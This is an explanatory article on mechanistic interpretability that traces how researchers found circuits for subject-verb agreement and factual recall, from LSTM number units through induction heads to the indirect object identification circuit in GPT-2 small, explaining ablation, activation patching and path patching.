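# Circuits for grammar and factual recall in language models

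## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A language model is a neural network that takes text and scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training method, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure from the model's internals. Researchers in the field usually explain a behaviour by proposing a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts, and the connections between them, that they think computes it.

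Much of this work concerns factual recall and grammar, mainly subject-verb agreement. Researchers were already looking for the units behind agreement in 2018, in an older type of network. The vocabulary of circuits came from research on image models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

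### A sentence on its way through a transformer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" has five tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines the inside of Pythia-1b, a small public model, to study agreement. Pythia-1b has embeddings with 2,048 entries, followed by sixteen layers. Each layer has eight attention heads and one feed-forward block (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) of 8,192 neurons.

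No layer replaces the vector. Each one adds to it:

vector after a layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at "cabinet" is the embedding of "cabinet" plus the outputs of 128 heads and 16 MLP blocks at that position. The model multiplies this sum by a final matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model handles the grammar correctly, "are" gets a higher score than "is".

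Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This description omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that for a fixed input this rescaling is close to multiplication by a constant. Researchers can therefore still divide the final score among the components that contributed to it.

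An attention head moves information between positions. In a model of this kind, it can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. At the last token, "cabinet", a head computes a query vector from the stream there and a key vector from the stream at each of the five positions. It scores how well the query matches each key, and a softmax turns the five scores into weights that add up to one. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages the five values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet". If "keys" has a weight of 0.9, most of what the head adds at "cabinet" comes from the vector at "keys". Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information it carries over.

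An MLP neuron works at one position and has no access to the others. It multiplies the vector there by its input weights, adds a constant, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. So a neuron at "keys" could respond to plural nouns and add a vector that marks the plural. (Real neurons are often less tidy and respond to several unrelated things, which many researchers put down to superposition, the storage of more concepts than the vector has dimensions.)

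This structure limits what an explanation of agreement can look like. The evidence that the subject is plural enters at the second token, and only attention heads can carry it to the fifth, where the model makes its prediction. The singular noun "cabinet" comes between the subject and the verb. Linguists call such a noun an attractor because it can lead speakers to use the wrong verb form. According to Yao and colleagues, even a minimal circuit has to recognise and store the subject's number, move it to the position of the prediction, and make the matching verb form more likely.

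### Two tasks with known answers

Subject-verb agreement suits this research because the right answer is never in doubt and changing one word reverses it. "The key to the cabinet" takes "is", while "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Two inputs that differ only in the property under study are called a minimal pair, and templates can generate hundreds of them. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to find candidate components and a separate 192 to test them. They used only single-token nouns and verbs, so that the two sentences in a pair line up position by position, and they counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. Otherwise, a model that always answered "is" would score 50%. The subject can be any distance before the verb, so a model can't solve the task using statistics about neighbouring words.

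For facts, a typical prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) pair this prompt with "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", where the answer is "English". To control the change between prompts, they require the two names to be of the same semantic type and to occupy the same token positions.

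An account of a factual recall circuit has to cover how the model retrieves the fact from its weights, as well as how the fact then moves through the model. The prompt about Merkel doesn't contain the word "German", so the model has to supply it from its weights. In the agreement sentence, by contrast, the plural noun is in the text, and the model has to carry its grammatical number to the right place.

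### What counts as a circuit

Most later work builds on the definition of a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues give in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They treat the model's computation as a graph. The nodes are terms in the forward pass, such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings, and the edges are the ways one term feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

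Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. Wang and colleagues took attention heads as their nodes and did not intervene on the MLPs. Other researchers use whole MLP blocks, single neurons, or *features*, meaning properties of the input that the activations encode. Features alone do not make a circuit. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a list of features shows what the model represents, but not how the model extracts them from the input and uses them. Circuits also vary in scope, and Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a task, which researchers define by a dataset of examples and score by averaging over it.

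A subgraph counts as a circuit only if it is responsible for the behavior being studied, and finding relevant information in the model's activations is not enough to show this. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read from the activations in some layer whether the subject is singular or plural, often accurately. But the probe has its own training and can pick up on patterns that the rest of the model ignores. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, point to work in which probes did well on meaningless labels that experimenters had assigned to words, and on linguistic properties that the model's own task had never required. They proposed removing the information and checking whether the model's predictions suffer. Researchers test circuits in a similar way, by changing something inside the model and measuring what happens to the output.

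### Measuring the output

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. For the plural sentence, it is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the same total, so the logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A difference of +3.5 means that "are" is about 33 times as probable as "is", and a difference of zero means that they are equally probable.

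Probability distorts the contribution of each component. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the effects of the other components. The logit difference is nearly linear in the residual stream, so contributions add up. It also cancels out anything that raises both candidates' logits equally, such as a component that raises the logits of verbs in general.

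The logit difference can make damage to a model look like a partial recovery of the right answer. If the model starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer, an intervention that simply damages it will flatten all its preferences and pull the logit difference up towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this weakness and advise checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

### Removing a part

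Ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative, to see what the model loses. The difficulty lies in choosing the replacement.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and removing it can do damage unrelated to the task.

*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so what it removes depends on the set. For example, averaging an attention head's output over equal numbers of sentences with singular and plural subjects removes information about the subject's number. If every subject in the set were plural, the average would still encode a plural subject.

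*Resample ablation* replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, drawn at random. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) prefer it because an average may be a value that the component never takes in normal operation. If a head outputs roughly +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, its mean is 0, which the rest of the network doesn't normally receive. *Causal scrubbing*, their paper, also describes a toy model in which the choice of method matters more. The model normally relies on module M2, but modules were randomly switched off during training, so it learned to use a third module, M3, whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero or to its mean barely changes performance, which makes M2 look irrelevant. Giving M2 its value from a random input makes the output much worse, because M2 is still active, so M3 does not take over, and the model relies on the wrong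 information.

A random input is a blunt instrument for agreement, though. Half the time it will have the same number as the original.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a chosen input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by its value from the clean run. Researchers measure the component's effect by how far the logit difference moves back towards its clean value, as a share of the gap between clean and corrupted. They repeat this for every head or layer of interest, and can also patch from the corrupted run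 into the clean one. To test a connection between two components, they use path patching, in which the new activation reaches only one chosen component downstream.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation picks out those that deal with the prompt's language. By the same logic, a Merkel–Gates pair will not reveal components that restrict the answer to the name of a language, since the model needs them equally for both prompts.

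Some early experiments on factual recall corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another subject. In OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap. They suspect that noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms by producing activations unlike those produced by ordinary text, and they recommend swapping.

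Here is a worked example with invented numbers. All the values are the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

| Run | Logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| Plural sentence, untouched | +3.5 |
| Singular sentence, untouched | −3.5 |
| Plural sentence, one head patched from the singular run | −1.0 |

Changing the noun moves the output by 7.0. Changing only the head's activation moves it by 3.5 + 1.0 = 4.5, so the head carries 4.5 / 7.0, or 64%, of the effect. At −1.0, the model favours "is" after a plural subject, which means the head passed on the information that the subject is singular and the rest of the network used it. If the patch had only erased the subject's number, the two verbs would have been level, for a score of 50%.

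### Necessary and sufficient

Yao and colleagues call this share the *sufficiency* of a component: exchanging its activation is enough to shift the verb towards the other sentence's answer. They set it against *necessity*, the share of the original logit difference that disappears under mean ablation:

necessity = (original difference − difference after ablation) / original difference

If heads only added their contributions to the output, the two scores would be equal. Suppose the invented head adds +2.25 on plural sentences and −2.25 on singular ones. Patching it moves the output by 4.5, as before. Mean ablation removes 2.25 and leaves +1.25, so the head's necessity is 2.25 / 3.5, which is again 64%.

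If the model also has a backup head that becomes active when the first head carries no signal, and the backup brings the difference back up to +2.8, necessity drops to 0.7 / 3.5, or 20%. Sufficiency stays at 64% if the backup does not react to a signal that is present but wrong. A researcher who ran only the ablation would conclude that the first head hardly matters. Such backups exist in trained models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups restored about 70% of what an ablation had removed, close to the rate in this example.

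Researchers differ on whether patching activations from the corrupted run into the clean one tests necessity or sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda call this a test of necessity, because it shows which activations the model needs to keep its answer. Yao and colleagues call it a test of sufficiency, because they ask whether the patch brings in the other answer. Both uses are legitimate with a minimal pair, since either sentence can serve as the clean one, but a reader comparing two papers has to check which is meant.

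The direction of the patch also affects which components turn up, so a search in only one direction can miss part of a circuit. Suppose a component C gives the right output only if A and B are both right, as when a later head depends on an earlier one. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run then has no effect, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the output and shows that A matters. If either A or B is enough, as with backup heads, corrupting A alone does no visible harm, and A's effect shows up only when it is restored in a corrupted run.

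A patch that restores the answer can also be uninformative, because a component in a late layer of the clean run has already received everything that the earlier layers computed. In the extreme case, patching the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer restores the answer completely, in any model and on any task, but doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues formalised this test and two related ones as the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. Even a perfect score would apply only to the prompts tested. The invented head might carry number across "to the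 cabinet" but play no part in a sentence with a relative clause. These tests also don't rule out that another set of components would score just as well, so passing them isn't enough to show that a circuit is the mechanism.

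## From testing grammar to finding the units that carry it, 2016 to 2021

Researchers tested neural networks on subject-verb agreement for some years before anyone looked for a circuit behind it. Most of those networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the standard architecture for language before transformers. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a fixed-size state from each word to the next. The LSTMs in these studies had no attention heads, so they could not look back at a subject such as "keys" when they reached the verb. The state had to retain the subject's number through the words in between.

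### The attractor test

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) asked whether an LSTM could learn to follow the structure of a sentence. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and used 9% of them to train a small LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of the test sentences. But most sentences are easy enough that a second network, which received only the common nouns, was wrong just 4.2% of the time.

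Attractors make the test harder because the rule "agree with the most recent noun" always fails when the last noun before the verb is an attractor. The LSTM got about 6% of such sentences wrong. With four attractors, its error rate rose to 17.6%, while networks that saw only nouns did worse than chance, so the LSTM had learned something about structure from the other words.

That network was trained on the agreement task itself. An LSTM of the same size trained only to predict the next word made eight times as many errors overall and fell below chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model from Google chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training on next-word prediction was not enough for an LSTM to learn agreement.

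Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, came to a different conclusion with a better-tuned LSTM. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could pick the verb form by associating barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods. To remove this shortcut, they made nonsense versions of their test sentences, replacing each content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. In English the LSTM chose the right verb form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. Always choosing the more common verb form would have scored 65.9% and 42.5%. They released the trained network, and the next two studies examined its internal workings.

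### Reading the state and changing it

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran the LSTM on 1,000 sentences, recorded its activations at every word, and labelled them with the number of the main verb (singular or plural). They then trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the label from the activations. The probe on the second layer's memory was 91% accurate on average when the LSTM went on to predict the right verb form, and 65% accurate when it went on to predict the wrong one.

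They then trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. The probe for the subject's position worked poorly on later words, which suggests that the LSTM stores number in a different form at the subject than afterwards. In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, so part of the problem seemed to lie in how the network had stored the subject.

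A probe's accuracy can come from the probe's own training, though. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Only memorisation can solve this control task, so they defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

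On part-of-speech tagging, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on random labels, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 4.5. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real labels (97.2%) but only 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. Barez and colleagues still present this check in their 2026 survey. This check doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this as a main limitation of probing.

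Giulianelli and colleagues had addressed that gap by using their probes to correct the LSTM. They paused it after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number, and calculated how to change the activations to reduce the probe's error. They then adjusted the activations slightly in that direction and ran the LSTM on the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones, with little change in its other predictions.

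The first of these gains amounts to only three more correct answers, since there were 41 original sentences. The 369 nonsense sentences, with 18 more correct answers, are better evidence. The gains are evidence that the network's later steps depend on the information the probe had found. The experiment did not provide a way for the LSTM to do better unaided, because the experimenters supplied the correct grammatical number.

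*Amnesic Probing*, however, tested the reverse intervention, removing information that probes could read, and found that high probe accuracy did not reliably predict a large loss in performance. The two studies examined different models and properties, so both results can be right. Researchers still have to intervene to find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read.

### Two number units and a syntax unit

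Linzen and colleagues had already plotted the activity of single units in their LSTM. One unit followed the number of the main subject and another the number of the most recent noun, but the researchers did not test what the network would do without these units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ran that test on the network from Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured agreement on sentences they had generated from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of structure and number.

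Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced the network's accuracy to about chance on sentences with an attractor. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
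| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. If setting a unit to zero only did general damage, the effect would not depend on the subject's number in this way.

To see how the units work, it helps to know how an LSTM updates its memory. Each unit has a memory cell, and at every word

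new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old memory, and an input gate near 0 blocks new content. A third gate controls how much of the memory the unit passes on.

In "The boys near the car greet", the forget gate of unit 776 drops at "boys" and clears the cell, while the input gate opens and lets the plural in. Over "near the car", the forget gate stays high and the input gate low, so the singular noun does not overwrite the plural. Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's outgoing weights favour plural verb forms. Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects. The input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject, and Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the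 number.

The gates need a signal for where the subject's phrase ends. To find units that encode syntax, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict the number of open phrases at each word from the activity of all the units. A small group of units had unusually large weights, and removing the whole group impaired agreement across an attractor. Only one of them, unit 1150, had activity that was easy to interpret. This activity rises from the subject to its verb and drops right afterwards, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. The unit's connections to the two number units are unusually strong compared with those units' other inputs. They push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored values while unit 1150 is active.

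The network could still handle short sentences after losing either long-range number unit because it also stores number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units that track the number of the latest noun. Removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten. The long-range units nearly always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb, and the researchers suggest that the short-range units may have interfered.

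This was a far more detailed account of agreement than a probe could give, and the main findings held up when Lakretz and colleagues retrained the network from different random starting points. The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. They inferred from its activity and weights that it controls the number units, but did not test this by cutting the connections. Removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy on hard sentences to chance, so the network can handle agreement at least partly without it. The ablation tests also left out agreement across a relative clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims". According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, LSTMs do poorly on such sentences.

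### What attention weights can show

Transformers seemed easier to inspect because each attention head produces readable weights over words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared these weights with grammatical relations. BERT is a Google transformer trained to fill in missing words, and its heads can attend to words on both sides. For each of its 144 heads, the paper treated the word with the highest weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical partner. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for a baseline that always picked the word at the best fixed distance. For subjects and verbs, the relation that matters for agreement, the best head reached only 58.5%, compared with a baseline of 45.5%. No single head did well on syntax as a whole, and *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*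 (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion.

A high attention weight can have little effect on a model's output. In BERT's layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to a marker that separates passages of text. Clark and colleagues estimated that changing this attention would barely alter the model's predictions. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when its function does not apply.

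In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued more generally against treating attention weights as explanations, because they found that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Other researchers replied that attention might still explain some predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned text classifiers built on LSTMs with a single attention mechanism. For transformers, a simpler reason for doubt is that the weights show where a head gets its information, but not what it copies or whether later layers use it.

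### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medical statistics. A drug for a disease might cause headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin might also affect the disease. The drug would then affect the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

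Their example concerns gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the language model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined three effects:

- total effect = ratio with "man" / ratio with "nurse" − 1, here about 92.6
- direct effect = the same calculation, but with "man" in the prompt and the chosen component held at its value for "nurse"
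- indirect effect = the same calculation, but with "nurse" in the prompt and the component set to its value for "man"

Measuring the indirect effect is a form of activation patching. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing ten of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and changing 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron.

In the same model, the effects of changing neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work in synergy. Some of the gap may come from measuring effects with ratios, because independent contributions to a ratio multiply. If each of ten neurons multiplied the ratio by 1.5, an effect of 0.5 each, their separate effects would sum to 5, but their joint effect would be about 57.

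Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to subject-verb agreement. They swapped the subject's number in six kinds of sentence and measured how much this changed the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right one's. When the subject stood next to the verb, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from 1,000 to 5,000, where an effect of 1,000 is a change of about 7 in the logit difference. Attractors lowered the effect, while adverbs between subject and verb raised it, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming.

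Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effect of each neuron and found two patterns. When the subject was next to the verb, the effects of the strongest neurons grew from layer to layer. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked at the very start and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The researchers interpret this as evidence of two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated ones. Transformer-XL, another language model, showed the same two patterns, while a third, XLNet, showed only one.

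The architecture may account for part of this contrast. Vig and colleagues had changed neurons at the position of the word they swapped. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, then in "The athlete confuses" they changed neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb, and even the last layer there affects the prediction directly. When an adverb separates the subject from the verb, a change at the subject's position can affect the prediction only through attention heads in later layers, so a change in the last layer must have no effect. The two patterns could then appear even if the model processed the subject's number the same way in both cases.

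Finlayson and colleagues also compared individual neurons by taking the top 5% in each layer for each kind of sentence and counting how many were the same. In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2, similar structures shared more neurons than dissimilar ones, so different structures seem to rely on partly different neurons. However, they had picked out that layer because it fitted their prediction best.

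Tests on attention heads gave no clear result. Swapping the subject's number produced small positive and negative effects that roughly cancelled out, and Finlayson and colleagues say these may be noise. The method they followed changes a head's attention weights but not the content the head copies. A head that always attends to the subject would have much the same weights for "key" and "keys", so the test could miss it even if it carried the number to the verb.

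By 2021, researchers who wanted to say that a model used a piece of information had to change that information and measure the result. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still distinguishes probing from causal analysis in this way. But the studies of transformers had measured each component's effect on the final output, which doesn't show which components feed into which others. Vig and colleagues left tracing specific paths to future work, and Finlayson and colleagues proposed changing groups of neurons and heads to see how they work together. The three connected units in the LSTM were still the closest thing to a circuit for agreement, and nobody had traced one in a transformer from the subject to the verb.

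## The first full circuit in a pretrained language model, 2021 to 2022

Elhage and colleagues studied how the components of a transformer feed into each other, using models small enough to understand from their weights. These toy transformers had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, so attention heads did all the computation between the embeddings and the logits.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

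Elhage and colleagues multiplied a head's query and key matrices into a single QK matrix, which determines where the head looks, and its value and output matrices into a single OV matrix, which determines what it copies from there. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, then

attention score from i to j = x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j

output of the head at i = sum over j of (attention weight from i to j) × W_OV · x_j

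In the one-layer models, a head reads only token embeddings, so the researchers could work out from the weights alone how strongly any token attends to any other, and how much attending to a token changes the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a table of these logit changes has 2.5 billion entries, so they had to summarize it. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which would help a model choose "are" after "keys".

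Because the two matrices work separately, what a single head copies from a token doesn't depend on where it copies it to. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and makes "mind" and "bay" more likely to come next. This helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of one-layer models.

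### Induction heads

With a second layer, an earlier head can affect a later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends, or its values, which changes what it copies. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, K-composition mattered most, and it mainly produced induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

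Take the random words "lamp river seven green lamp". If the sequence is repeating, the next word should be "river".

1. At "river", a head in the first layer attends to the token just before it and adds a vector that encodes "lamp". This is a previous token head, and it does the same at every position.
2. At the second "lamp", an induction head in the second layer computes its query from "lamp". Its keys come from what the previous token head wrote, so the best match is the position of "river", where the key encodes "lamp".
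3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "river" and raises its logit.

If "river" does come next, the same steps then lead to "seven". A one-layer model of this type can't do this, because the key at "river" would encode only "river" itself. The rule does not depend on which words usually follow each other, and the induction heads still worked when Elhage and colleagues tested them on random tokens repeated three times. (They later found a bug in their measure of composition. Their correction leaves the role of the previous token head intact, but two of the induction heads turned out to rely as well on a head that attends to the last several tokens.)

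In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers at different stages of training. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. The gap between their loss at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models made this jump only when the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include the previous token's key.

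In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of context. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models, so their proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models rested on correlations. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on other heads, whose output encodes the task. Many of these other heads were induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads do matter more for the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues used, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms this in three further models.

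### Indirect object identification

An induction head works as part of a two-head circuit. Wang and colleagues set out to find all the heads that GPT-2 small, a pretrained model with 12 layers of 12 heads, uses for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model has to predict the indirect object of a sentence. For example, if a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".

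This task is partly grammar and partly copying from context. John is the grammatical subject, so he is the giver and someone else has to receive the drink. But both names are in the text, and a model can get the answer by copying the name that occurs only once. The task requires no stored fact, so a circuit for it can't show how a model recalls that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigned some probability to words such as "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI, about 80%, probably because it counts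 an answer as correct only if the right name has a higher logit than every other token.

For their ablations, they needed an average that keeps the sentence's grammar but loses the information about which name is which. They computed it from prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these prompts, so the average also loses the information that a name was repeated.

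### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not whether it acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It requires an original prompt, a new prompt (here the version with three unrelated names), a sender and a receiver. The sender is one attention head, and the receiver can be the queries, keys or values of some later heads, or the final residual stream.

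1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its saved output from the original prompt, and let the MLP blocks recompute. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to this value, let everything after it recompute, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

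Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through them, so any change at the receiver must have come from the sender, either directly or through MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

They worked backwards from the answer, starting with the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then made those heads' queries the receiver, found the heads that influenced those queries, and continued towards the start of the sentence. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the method into a general way to state and test claims about which paths through a model matter.

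### From two names to one

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table names each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it adds there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the earlier "John" |
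| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | also the position of the earlier "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers later heads away from the first "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
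| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The early heads detect that "John" is a repeat. The duplicate token heads do this directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads do it indirectly, using the mechanism from the toy models. The previous token heads have marked "went" as the word after "John", so the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went". Normally an induction head would then promote "went" as the next word, but in this circuit later heads use its output as a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model converts the induction heads' output into this signal.

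The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence. From the final "to", they direct about half of their attention to the second "John", read the information the early heads wrote there, and pass it to the queries of the name movers. The name movers would otherwise attend to both names. This signal inhibits their attention to John's position, so they put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each name mover's OV matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

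The S-inhibition signal could mean "ignore the name John" or "ignore the name in this position". To find out which, the researchers replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with those from altered prompts. In one set, they swapped the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is now where "Mary" stands in the original. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. In another set, they kept the order but replaced the names with random ones, and the difference fell only to 2.45. Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more, so the circuit mostly passes on a pointer to a place in the sentence and moves the word itself only at the last step.

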